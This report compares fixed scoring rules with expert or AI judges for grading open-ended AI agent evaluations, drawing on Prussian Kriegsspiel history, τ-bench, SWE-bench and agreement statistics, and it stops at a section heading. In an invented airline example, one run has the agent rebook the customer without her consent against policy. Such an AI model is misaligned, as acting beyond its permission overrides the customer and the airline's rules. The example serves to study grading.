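# Rules or expert judges for scoring open-ended AI agent evaluations

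## What it means to adjudicate an open-ended agent task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a search function or a booking system, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes harm nobody. Some test tasks have one right answer, which a program can look up. Many of the tasks people want agents to do have no single right answer, so a person or a program has to decide whether the agent succeeded. That decision is called adjudication, and the person or program making it is the adjudicator.

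Military wargames also lack a known correct answer, because the battle never took place, so an umpire rules on what each move achieves. Umpires have done this since the Prussian games of the 1820s, and wargamers still argue over how strictly umpires should have to follow rules. Designers of agent evaluations face a similar choice between a fixed rule and the judgement of an expert, which is often another AI.

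### A stranded passenger

In an invented task, an airline has cancelled Lena Fischer's Friday morning flight from Lisbon to Oslo, where she has a wedding at 4 p.m. on Saturday. The airline's customer-service agent receives her complaint and is instructed to settle it within company policy. The policy allows free rebooking on any of the airline's own flights over the next two days, a hotel room if she has to stay overnight, or a full refund. It also forbids the agent to change a booking without the customer's consent. The sandbox contains a copy of the booking database, tools for searching and changing it, and a second language model that plays Fischer.

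Suppose the developer runs this task four times. In the Friday run, Fischer chooses the evening flight and lands before midnight. In the Saturday run, she would rather sleep in Lisbon, so the agent books a hotel room and a morning flight that lands at eleven. In the refund run, she takes a refund and finds her own seat on another airline, which gets her to Oslo earlier than any other option. In the unasked run, the agent puts her on the Friday evening flight without asking and tells her afterwards.

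The customer reaches the wedding in every run, but sensible people could still disagree about which runs succeeded. In the refund run, she had to solve the problem herself, though she may have been happiest with that result. In the unasked run, the agent broke company policy, but the final booking was the same as in the Friday run.

A run's trajectory is its full record, including every message and tool call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader is the logic that scores some part of the trajectory or outcome. An automated grader applies fixed checks, such as comparing database entries. An AI judge is a language model that scores another system's work, usually using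 a written list of criteria called a rubric. The Friday and unasked runs have the same outcome and differ only in their trajectories, so checking the final database cannot distinguish them.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013) classifies adjudication methods by how much freedom the adjudicator has. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) matches each method to a counterpart in AI evaluation.

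Under rigid adjudication, predetermined rules, data and procedures decide the result, as in chess. The AI counterpart is a fixed scoring rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used example, simulates retail and airline customer service. Its program compares the final database with a target state and searches the agent's messages for required information, and a run passes only if both checks succeed. For Fischer, the rule might require the database to end with her on the Friday evening flight at no charge. The Friday and unasked runs would then pass, and the Saturday and refund runs would fail, although nothing in the agent's instructions ruled them out.

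Yao and colleagues knew about this problem and addressed it when they wrote the tasks. If the simulated customer's instructions omit a preferred payment method, for instance, the customer may answer differently from one run to the next, and the final database will differ too. So they wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, removed the ambiguity and tried again until they were confident that only one end state was possible. They ran each retail task more than forty times as a check. Using the same method here would mean giving Fischer a hidden instruction to insist on arriving on Friday and to refuse a refund. The rule would then be fair, but the task would no longer be open-ended in the way that made it hard to adjudicate. The run in which the agent did not ask would still pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which adopts the same check of the final state, acknowledges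 that this check does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

Free adjudication relies on the adjudicator's professional judgement and experience. The handbook compares it to judging an art show. In AI evaluation, this is holistic grading, where a judge reads the trajectory and decides. Most judges would pass the Friday and Saturday runs and fail the unasked one. The refund run could go either way, since one judge may care most about when Fischer arrived and another about how little the agent did for her. The method provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

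Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the result the rules give and lets the lead adjudicator modify or overrule it. The handbook's definition puts no limit on that power. Epstein's version limits it and requires a stated reason, so the AI counterpart is a rubric with bounded discretion. This report uses the term in Epstein's stricter sense from here on. In Fischer's case, the airline's rule would give the first verdict, and the judge could reverse it either because the airline got her to Oslo in time by a route she chose or because the agent changed her booking without consent.

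| Run | Rigid | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday evening flight, her choice | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Saturday flight and hotel, her choice | Fail | Pass: she agreed and arrives in time | Pass |
| Refund, she books elsewhere | Fail | Fail: neither ground applies | Depends on the judge |
| Friday evening flight, without asking her | Pass | Fail: no consent | Probably fail |

The rigid and semi-rigid columns both show a success rate of 50 per cent, but their verdicts differ on half the runs. A developer who compared only the totals would conclude that the choice of method made no difference.

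Usually the designer puts a rubric in the AI judge's prompt and the judge picks a score. Epstein places this closest to free adjudication, which seems right by the definitions because no rule has produced a first result for the judge to keep or overturn. A rubric alone therefore does not make a procedure semi-rigid.

The handbook also distinguishes closed from open adjudication by who takes part in the ruling. In closed adjudication, the adjudication team decides without the players. In open adjudication, the opposing sides meet in something like a facilitated discussion and determine the result themselves. (Wargamers also speak of open and closed games, but those terms refer to how much information each side receives.) Some writers, including Turnitsa (2016) in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, put open adjudication on the same scale as the other methods. The handbook's arrangement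 is easier to work with, since a group can reach a ruling through discussion with or without a rulebook as a starting point. The grading described so far is closed, because the agent takes no part in the verdict. In an open version, the agent could argue that a refund served Fischer best before anyone ruled on the run.

### Resolving a move and scoring the work

Adjudication covers two jobs, resolving and scoring, and the Fischer task needs both. Resolving means determining what the agent's actions bring about while it is working, such as whether the evening flight has a seat, whether Fischer accepts the Saturday one, or whether she loses patience and asks for a manager. Scoring means deciding whether the work was good enough once the run is over.

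Wargame umpires mainly decide the outcomes of players' actions. At the U.S. Naval War College, they evaluate the actions and report the results so that play can continue. Separate analysts gather data during the game, study the record afterwards and report to the sponsor, normally within two months. *Adjudication*, a set of notes for a 2020 Australian Defence Force wargaming course, gives the umpire's work a second purpose, supporting the later analysis. For that, analysts need the reasoning behind each move and a record detailed enough to trace a strange result to its source. Neither the umpires nor the analysts need to mark the players' work as a pass or a fail.

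Graders in agent evaluations score finished runs, while other parts of the test determine what happens during a run. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, a Python function determines the effect of each database action and gives the same result every time, while a language model improvises the customer's replies. A wargamer would call the database side rigid and the customer side close to free, though most people would describe the test as rule-scored.

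Some evaluations use an AI game master, a language model that decides what happens when agents act. Concordia, an open-source framework for putting language-model agents into simulated social situations, has such a game master. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, used it to run a contest with scenarios such as haggling and collective action by workers. Their game master determined the result of each attempted action and also computed the agents' scores. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a Concordia study in which agents play government institutions, the game master resolved actions and a separate AI judge scored the transcripts for integrity failures against a rubric. Separating the jobs is attractive because a game master that does both can misread an action once and carry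 the mistake into both the events and the scores.

Resolving also affects scores when the scoring rule stays the same. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent on 375 tasks, changing only the language model that played the customer. Across seven such models, the agent's mean score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent. On the fifty airline tasks it ranged from 64 to 92 per cent, though each model played the customer only once per task, so some of that spread is due to chance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a smaller gap of nearly nine points between two versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model playing the customer.

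Part of the trouble is that simulated customers are too helpful. One of Jain and Sandhu's gave a name and phone number in its opening message, although its instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Early disclosure like this barely changed the pass rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 such tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with them and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The people were role-playing too, so the human figure only approximates the success rate in real service calls.

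The wargaming record therefore applies most directly to simulated customers and game masters, which do an umpire's work. Applying it to graders requires more care. An umpire's ruling changes the rest of the game because the players respond to it, and a bad ruling is hard to undo. The *Adjudication* notes list the obstacles: the software may not allow a return to an earlier point, the schedule has no slack, and players cannot forget what happened the first time. A grader's verdict does not change the trajectory, so anyone can score the same run repeatedly and count how often the verdict changes.

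Wargamers and benchmark builders also need different things from a ruling. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports Pete Pellegrino's warning to fellow wargamers that if they focus on adjudication output rather than player decisions, they have their eye "on the wrong ball". A wargame can still be useful despite a doubtful ruling if the players' reasoning was worth hearing. But a benchmark score consists entirely of rulings, so wargamers' tolerance for rough ones is a poor guide for people who build benchmarks.

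Epstein tested the methods on 378 player actions from an AI-refereed exercise, with the players' moves scripted and the dice rolls fixed. In his worked example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty is 9 and the roll gets a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds. An AI judge using its own discretion sets the difficulty at 12 and adds no bonus, so the same action fails. Because the moves were scripted, no ruling could alter what players did later, which makes the umpire's position closer to a grader's. But the umpire was still judging whether an action would work, not the quality of a finished piece of work. Epstein calls the transfer to rubric-graded work "an argument and not a result" until someone runs the same comparison there.

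### Measuring an adjudicator

Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same verdict. If an AI judge scores the same 100 trajectories on Monday and Tuesday, and 12 verdicts differ, its noise floor is 12 per cent. Some unreliability comes from the task itself. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and Fischer's refund run shows that her task does not yet meet that standard.

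Validity is the degree to which verdicts match what the evaluation's designers want to measure. It differs from consistency because, in Epstein's words, "Stable is not the same as right". A program that passes any run whose last message contains the word "resolved" has a noise floor of zero, since it always gives the same run the same verdict. But if 70 of 100 runs pass, and only 40 of those 70 customers have a way to travel, then 30 of the passes are wrong.

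An adjudicator can be wrong in two directions. A false pass is bad work scored as success, and a false fail is good work scored as failure. Suppose an expert and an automated grader both go through the same 100 runs, and treat the expert as correct for the moment:

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Grader: fail | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

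Across 100 runs, the grader makes 5 false passes and 15 false fails, so it puts the agent's success rate at 50 per cent, while the expert puts it at 60. If it made 15 false passes instead of 5, its figure would match the expert's even though 30 of its verdicts would be wrong. A published error rate also depends on its denominator. The 5 false passes are 12.5 per cent of the 40 bad runs but 10 per cent of the 50 runs the grader passed.

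Yao and colleagues concede that their rule allows false passes. An agent may violate policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the target state. Anthropic describes an apparent false fail on a flight-booking problem from a successor to the same benchmark. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and arranged something better for the customer than the answer the test expected, and the grader failed it. That fail was wrong if the evaluation measures service to customers, but arguably right if it measures whether agents respect the airline's intentions. Evaluators therefore have to define success before they can count false passes and false fails.

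Raw agreement between two adjudicators flatters them, because they would agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the grader and the expert agree on 45 passes and 35 failures, so observed agreement is 0.80. The grader passes 50 per cent of the runs and the expert passes 60 per cent. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the runs and both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

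Now suppose the expert and the grader each pass 90 of 100 easier runs, agreeing on 81 passes and 1 failure. Agreement rises to 82 per cent, but chance alone would produce the same figure (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is zero and the grader has shown no ability to find the bad runs.

Kappa does not distinguish false passes from false fails. It also gives the expert's scores no special weight, so swapping the two adjudicators leaves it unchanged. Kappa is most informative when compared with the kappa between two experts who scored the same runs independently. If the experts have a kappa of only 0.6 with each other, a grader that has a kappa of 0.6 with either of them agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

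## The case for fixed rules

One way to keep two experts from scoring the same run differently is to fix the standard before the run begins and leave them no discretion. In 1824 the Prussian army adopted a wargame built largely on that principle. An artillery lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, designed the game, which officers soon called the Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". Players wrote orders for imaginary troops, and an umpire moved lead blocks across a topographic map in turns that each stood for two minutes of battle. Within a few weeks, the chief of the general staff obtained a royal edict ordering the game for every regiment, according to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) by the University of Würzburg's Conflict Simulation Group.

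### One exchange of fire

Suppose a Red half-battalion of 450 infantrymen stands in the open and fires at a Blue half-battalion of the same size, 200 paces away. The umpire measures the distance and rolls Die I, one of five dice Reisswitz designed for the game. Each face has several numbers, for different kinds of attack and different ranges, and the umpire reads only the one for this kind of fire at 200 paces. If that number is 9, Blue loses nine points. (The rolls here are invented, but the procedure and the unit strengths are Reisswitz's.) A half-battalion starts with 90 points, each representing five men, so Blue has lost 45 men. The umpire records this by moving Blue's pin nine dots down a printed table.

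Both sides act in the same turn, so Blue fires back and the umpire rolls for that too. In the next turn Red scores 8, which takes Blue's losses to 17 points. Blue has now lost more than 15 points, a sixth of its starting strength, so the umpire swaps its block for a shorter one marked 5/6. The shorter block leaves a gap in the Blue line that enemy troops can pass through. At 45 points the umpire takes the half-battalion off the map, because a unit that had lost half its men would no longer fight effectively.

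If Red charges instead, the umpire chooses a die according to the odds. Die I is for equal numbers and gives either side an even chance, Die II is for odds of 3:2, and so on up to Die V for 4:1 (Heinemann 2024, *Kriegsspiel dice*). Under the rules, the umpire then adjusts the choice for terrain, unit types and the situation. An attacker with three times the defender's numbers starts with Die IV, but if the circumstances make its position three dice worse, the umpire rolls Die I. The result determines the casualties and whether the loser falls back, retreats in disorder or routs.

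Two umpires ruling on the same charge should therefore use the same die, and so the same odds, though they may roll different results. Reisswitz wanted that uncertainty. He argued that frightened troops and misjudged distances make real fire erratic, and that if similar attacks always had the same result, players would work out the best one mathematically and never need their reserves. An automated grader doesn't need dice, because the work it scores is already finished.

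### What Reisswitz left to the umpire

The dice settled only part of the game. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012), the game required at least two umpires, one to move the troops and one to determine the results of attacks and record losses. The second umpire did mostly arithmetic, but the first had to decide how a subordinate would understand an ambiguous order, how long a courier would take to deliver it and what each side could see. Umpires also devised the opening situation and ruled on anything the rulebook omitted.

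Historians disagree about how much Reisswitz's rulebook omitted. Vego writes that the rules covered virtually every contingency, so umpires calculated the results of engagements and nobody debated them. Schuurman (2017), in *Models of war 1770–1830*, finds the rules "remarkably short and sketchy" for such a sophisticated game and calls the umpire a "rule sink", someone who absorbed the complexity that the rulebook left out. Reisswitz knew that extra rules could have prevented foolish moves, but he thought they would distract players from the main issues, so the umpire forbade such moves instead.

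Schuurman could not consult some of Reisswitz's tables, so his account may understate how detailed the rules were. It still fits how the two umpires divided their work better than Vego's does. Combat was decided almost entirely by fixed rules, but interpreting orders was left almost entirely to judgment, so even the standard example of a rule-bound wargame relied on a good deal of discretion.

### Rules in a computer

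Schuurman compares Reisswitz's umpire to a computer game, since each handles the rules so that the players need not. A computer can take over the whole job only if somebody can state all of it as rules. For combat losses, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester supplied an early candidate in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He supposed that in modern combat each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

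dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

R and B are the numbers of Red and Blue soldiers still fighting, and the constants r and b are the rates at which one Red or one Blue soldier puts enemies out of action. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − bB² stays constant during the fight. If both sides shoot equally well, and 1,000 Reds fight 800 Blues until no Blues are left, the starting numbers are enough to calculate that √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 Reds survive, without anyone having to judge the outcome.

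From the 1950s, American military analysts wrote combat rules into computer programs. Carmonette, a model from the U.S. Army's Operations Research Office, simulated small ground battles and drew random numbers where Reisswitz's umpire had rolled dice. Other models applied Lanchester-type equations to whole theatres of war. Such a program is purely rigid adjudication because it can return only the results its rules produce.

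Fixed rules give the same result each time they are applied to the same inputs, even when that result is absurd. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models*, James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa (1991) studied a very simple deterministic model in which each side called up reserves when the battle reached set thresholds. Giving one side more troops sometimes turned its victory into a defeat, even though the program applied the rules correctly. Because the results were repeatable, the three researchers could rerun the battle with small changes until they saw the pattern. A human umpire would probably have overruled the odd result, and nobody would have learned how the rule behaved.

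### A wargame run 24 times

The best-known recent defence of written rules comes from *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report on a Taiwan wargame by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published it in January 2023. Their game simulated a Chinese amphibious invasion in 2026, and they ran it 24 times. In most runs the invasion failed, and all the forces involved lost many ships, aircraft and lives.

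The CSIS team wanted rules with a stated analytical basis, rather than personal judgement, to determine combat results. It based some rules on history. For example, it studied the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land. It derived others from weapons data, such as the number of ballistic missiles needed to cover an airfield. Most rules combined the two methods.

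Another reason for using fixed rules was that they stayed the same from the first game to the last. The team played a base scenario three times and then changed its assumptions, such as whether a particular American missile could hit ships at sea. If an umpire had ruled on each battle afresh, a different ending might have reflected either the new assumption or a change in the umpire's thinking. Fixed rules remove the second explanation, but luck and differences between players remain, and 24 games spread over many scenarios are too few to average those out.

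The team also objected to secrecy. The U.S. military classifies most of its own games on the subject, and the team saw no rigorous analysis of an invasion that the public could examine. Written rules give an outsider something specific to dispute. A critic might say, for example, that landings from 1944, 1945 and 1982 are a poor guide to one in 2026. Choosing those landings also took expert judgement, but the designers recorded that judgement and made it before play, when they could not yet know which side a rule would favour in a given battle.

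### How an automated grader works

Automated graders for AI agents also contain decisions that people made in advance. One example is the grader for SWE-bench, a test of whether an agent can repair software, introduced by Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues in *SWE-bench: Can Language Models Resolve Real-World GitHub Issues?* (2023). The grader uses unit tests, which are short programs that run code and check the result.

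Jimenez and colleagues searched twelve open-source Python projects for cases where a volunteer had fixed a reported problem and had also added or changed tests. For each case, they ran the tests on the code as it was before the fix, and again with the fix applied. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it detect the problem, while tests that passed both times check that nothing else has broken. The researchers discarded any case without a test of the first kind and kept 2,294 tasks.

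Suppose a user reports that a calendar function crashes on 29 February, and a volunteer repairs it. The agent receives the report and the old code, but not the tests that came with the repair. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its changes to a clean copy of the project, adds the hidden tests and runs them. One test checks that the day after 29 February 2024 is 1 March, and forty others check ordinary dates. The agent passes only if all 41 tests pass, so a repair that handles leap years but breaks New Year's Eve scores zero. The grader never compares the agent's code with the volunteer's, so any repair that produces the right dates passes, however different or ugly it is.

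The customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues uses a stricter comparison. For each task, they listed the database actions that a correct agent would take. After a run, the program computes a fingerprint of the database, a short code that changes if any entry changes. It then reloads the original database, carries out the listed actions and computes a second fingerprint. If the two differ, the run fails. Its other check, the search of the agent's messages, is nearly as literal and ignores only commas and capital letters.

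In Lena Fischer's case, an agent could search for flights in any order and still match the Friday evening booking. If it also gave her a €50 goodwill voucher, the fingerprints would differ and it would fail, even if the airline had no objection. It would also fail if it told her the refund was "about three hundred euros" when the program checked for "312".

Both graders are rigid, but the unit tests leave the agent much more freedom because they accept any code that behaves as specified, while the database comparison accepts only one end state. How well a fixed rule scores open-ended work therefore depends a great deal on what its author chose to check.

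### The argument and its premises

The case for such graders rests on four claims:

1. The same work gets the same score.
2. The standard is public before play begins.
3. Evaluators can compare systems across years and laboratories, because the standard does not move.
4. Scoring is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

If all four hold, anyone who wants to measure and compare agents should use a fixed rule wherever they can write a good one.

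Consistent scoring matters most when evaluators are measuring an agent's reliability. Yao and colleagues run each task several times and report the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. Suppose an agent does the task perfectly every time, but a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of runs at random. The agent would have only about a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of appearing to succeed eight times in a row, so it would look unreliable. A deterministic program adds no such noise, though a test suite can still give varying results if it depends on the clock, the network or a library's version. SWE-bench's maintainers reduced that problem in 2024 by running every test inside a container, a sealed copy of the required software.

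Consistency also helps adjudicators keep the trust of the people they judge. Heinemann reports that Julius Naumann, who published a Prussian wargame ruleset in 1877, warned that players would see an umpire's discretionary rulings as biased and suggested that dice could reduce the problem.

The claim about a public standard needs qualifying, because Kriegsspiel players were not meant to know the rules. In Asterisk's *Shall We Play a Game*, the historian Jon Peterson explains that Reisswitz wanted them to give orders as a commander would, uncertain of the result. Today's hobbyists have kept the idea, and the International Kriegsspiel Society's *Rules* page advises players not to read the rules beforehand, so that they do not start playing the system. The Prussian experience suggests why, since many officers came to use the rules to win instead of to study war, according to the Naval Postgraduate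 School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

SWE-bench makes a similar compromise. The agent does not see the hidden tests while it works, but researchers can download and criticise them. A defender of rules needs only this weaker kind of publicity, in which the standard is fixed in advance and open to the people who will rely on the score. Even this compromise is hard to maintain, because once the tests and the original repairs are on the internet, developers may train a later model on them, deliberately or not.

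Fixed rules also make it easier to compare results over time. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o model solved 33 per cent of a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 500 tasks. A panel of experts would have struggled to hold its standard constant over those fifteen months while new models kept arriving. Other conditions did change, since the two laboratories used different software around their models to search files and run commands, and the newer model had more opportunity to learn from published solutions. But the fixed pass mark makes it possible to discuss what caused the rise, which is too large for differences in tooling to be the obvious explanation.

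Fixed rules save expert labour. Eight attempts at each of 500 tasks produce 4,000 runs. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, whereas computers can run the tests in parallel and finish within hours or days. But an AI judge can also read thousands of trajectories, so this argument now favours rules only over human judges. Rules also take a lot of work to write. The trial runs that Yao and colleagues did for each retail task are worthwhile only if many people use the benchmark afterwards.

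### Formulas against clinicians

The best evidence on whether rules are more accurate than experts comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do, such as whether a parolee will reoffend or a student will get good grades. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, while in statistical or mechanical prediction, a formula combines it in the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and in all but one the formula did as well as the experts or better.

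William Grove, David Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, repeated the comparison of clinicians with formulas, using 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The clinicians' experience made little difference. In a large share of the studies the two methods were about equal, which still favours formulas because they cost much less to apply.

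Part of the explanation is that people apply their own standards unevenly. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted simple formulas to imitate the judgements of 29 individual clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality-test profiles. The formulas generally diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula gave each piece of evidence the same weight every time, though it contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

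This finding about consistency carries over fairly well to agent evaluation. A judge who considers customer consent in one run and forgets it in the next will do worse than a checklist that always includes it. The main result, about accuracy, carries over less well. Grove and colleagues could tell which method was more accurate by checking predictions against later events, such as whether a parolee reoffended. No later event will show whether Fischer's refund was a success. The airline's rule defines the outcome in her case rather than predicting it, so comparing the rule's accuracy with an expert's requires some other standard, usually the verdict of more experts.

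Researchers also usually fitted the formulas to past cases with known results, an advantage that many graders lack. A benchmark author has no such data and must decide which checks to include by thinking about the task. This may do less harm than it seems to, because Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models*, found that formulas with equal or even random weights often beat experts, provided that people had chosen sensible variables and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. But a grader that reads only the final database is missing a variable, and no choice of weights will show whether the agent asked before changing the booking.

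Some agent work eventually produces a recorded outcome. Programmers may have to undo a software repair a month later, or a customer may call back with the same complaint. Evaluators could collect such cases and test whether a fixed rule or an expert better predicted the outcomes. This would repeat Meehl's comparison fairly and give defenders of rules much stronger evidence than an analogy with parole boards.

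### Rules have to anticipate success

The main objection to fixed rules is that their author must foresee what success will look like. Meehl himself gave the classic example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema on a given night, because he nearly always does. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs, and its author could not have listed every such event.

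Open-ended tasks produce many cases that a fixed rule doesn't anticipate, and some of these are good outcomes. A capable agent may find a better solution than the one the task's author intended, as Claude Opus 4.5 apparently did with its airline loophole. This should happen more often as agents become more inventive, so a rule that worked well for weak agents may penalise strong ones.

One reply is that experts see too many exceptions to the rule. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could overrule it. The clinicians tended to make more wrong corrections than right ones. This is good evidence against unlimited discretion in prediction, but it does not help with a task where the rule leaves out something everyone agrees is important.

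Defenders of rules have a better argument, which is that people can correct a rule in public, while an expert's private lapse is harder to find and undo. For example, some of SWE-bench's hidden tests checked for things that the problem report never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a particular warning message that the agent could not have known to produce. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's authors had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks for unclear instructions and unfair tests. They published the reviewers' annotations along with the 500 tasks they kept, which were later used to score GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators who have saved an agent's old repairs can also rescore them under the corrected rule.

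The Kriegsspiel went through the same process more slowly. Reisswitz had based his casualty figures on shooting-range tests published in 1813, and they turned out to be far too high. A group of officers began reworking them in 1826 and, after trial games, published a supplement with corrected tables in 1828. The Berlin wargaming society raised the effect of infantry fire again in 1846. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz's rules of 1862 accounted for breech-loading rifles, which could hit troops at 900 paces, compared with 400 for muskets. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, counts 18 surviving rulesets from 1824 to 1903. Sixteen require dice, one leaves them to the umpire's choice and one drops them, which contradicts the common story that rule-bound games died out in the 1870s.

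Correcting a rule, though, means that earlier scores can't be compared with later ones unless someone rescores the old work, and that comparability was part of what made a fixed standard attractive. Somebody also has to notice that the rule is wrong. The 93 developers did that by reading tasks and judging them, as the Prussian officers had done by comparing casualty figures with their sense of what a battle was like. Experts therefore have to use their judgement to maintain the rules, even if no expert assigns the individual scores.

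Rule-writers also cannot keep adding exceptions indefinitely. Vego reports that until the 1870s Prussian officers disliked wargames because complicated rules made the games cumbersome and slow. Tschischwitz responded by shortening and simplifying his rules, while Jakob Meckel and Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed returning many of the decisions to the umpire. A computer can handle a long rulebook, but people still have to write the rules, check them and explain them to those who will rely on the scores.

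## The case for expert judges

Jakob Meckel, a Prussian first lieutenant who had fought in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, thought the rulebook had made wargames worse at preparing officers for battle. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes the complaints he published in 1873. He argued that calculating losses from tables slowed the game and added little realism. The rules also made it harder for umpires to pass on what they knew about fighting. This made the job unattractive, and Meckel found that bored or incapable umpires often ran the games.

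### Meckel's compromise

Meckel's main example was an attack by three Red platoons on two Blue ones in a strong defensive position. Red has to cross open ground under fire. If it loses a third of its men on the way, it arrives with the same numbers as Blue, so the usual procedure gives it a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this was absurd, because Red's morale would suffer long before it had lost that many men. The procedure treated the whole attack as one calculation and ignored how shaken the survivors were.

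His solution kept the dice and the tables. After each round of combat, the umpire considered the troops' physical condition and morale and chose one of five columns in the table, from "smallest effect" to "greatest effect". In the version Meckel published in 1875, a platoon that fires for two and a half minutes at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away scores between 5 and 20 hits in the smallest-effect column, depending on the die, and between 60 and 120 in the greatest-effect column. Even the worst roll in the greatest-effect column gives three times as many hits as the best roll in the smallest-effect column, so the umpire's opinion could matter far more than luck, though he could not go beyond the limits of the table.

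Schuurman thinks these changes may well have made the game more realistic but almost certainly did not make it easier to play. The umpire now had to consult a table several times during a single attack.

### A game without dice or tables

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had run the general staff's intelligence section during the same war, worried that officers were giving up on wargames. According to Vego, he blamed the trouble beginners had with tables and loss calculations. The Spectator's *Kriegsspiel*, an 1884 review of the English translation of Verdy's book, quotes the explanation he usually heard: "We have no one here who knows how to conduct the game properly."

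In 1876 Verdy proposed dropping the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. He borrowed the idea from staff rides, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops through written orders, but he used a map instead of the ground. The umpire of a staff ride decided each battle as he saw fit, but he had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards.

The two teams sat in separate rooms. The umpire described the general situation to both, then gave each side its own mission and only the information a real commander would have had. In Verdy's worked example, a small East force near Leipzig has to protect its division's left flank and find out what the enemy is doing around Zwenkau. It has two battalions of infantry, two squadrons of cavalry and one battery of artillery. The commander writes his orders, and the umpire uses a ruler to work out how far the troops can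 move. Once the umpire decides the opposing forces can see each other, play continues turn by turn.

Suppose East's infantry then attacks a farm that West is defending. The umpire might consider how much cover the attackers have, how tired they are and whether their artillery can reach the farm, and then announce that the attack has failed with heavy losses. He has no table for weighing these factors and must use his own judgment. After each step of the example, Verdy analyses the decisions and often explains what a commander should have done instead.

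Verdy's wargame club had made similar changes almost twenty years earlier, and Meckel wrote that players had begun "emancipating themselves from the rules". Schuurman reports that most later German wargames were free ones. Most of the surviving rulesets Henning counted require dice, but this may not contradict Schuurman, since a free game hardly needs a published ruleset.

Verdy had made the game easier to learn but harder to run well. Writers at the time warned that free games needed very good umpires, and some recommended free games for the general staff and rigid games for ordinary regiments. The reviewer in The Spectator thought good umpires were probably as rare as good commanders and blamed the shortage for the game's limited popularity in England. A regiment now needed an umpire with trustworthy judgement, who may have been harder to find than one who had mastered the old system's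 tables.

One famous case suggests that free wargames could produce sound conclusions. Before the First World War, the German and Russian general staffs each used a free wargame to test a campaign in East Prussia much like the one they fought there in 1914, and they reached similar conclusions. The Germans based their preparations on those conclusions and won the battle of Tannenberg, while the Russians did not act on theirs. But the case is famous partly because the games turned out to be right, so it gives little idea of how often umpires were wrong.

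### Problems with no past cases

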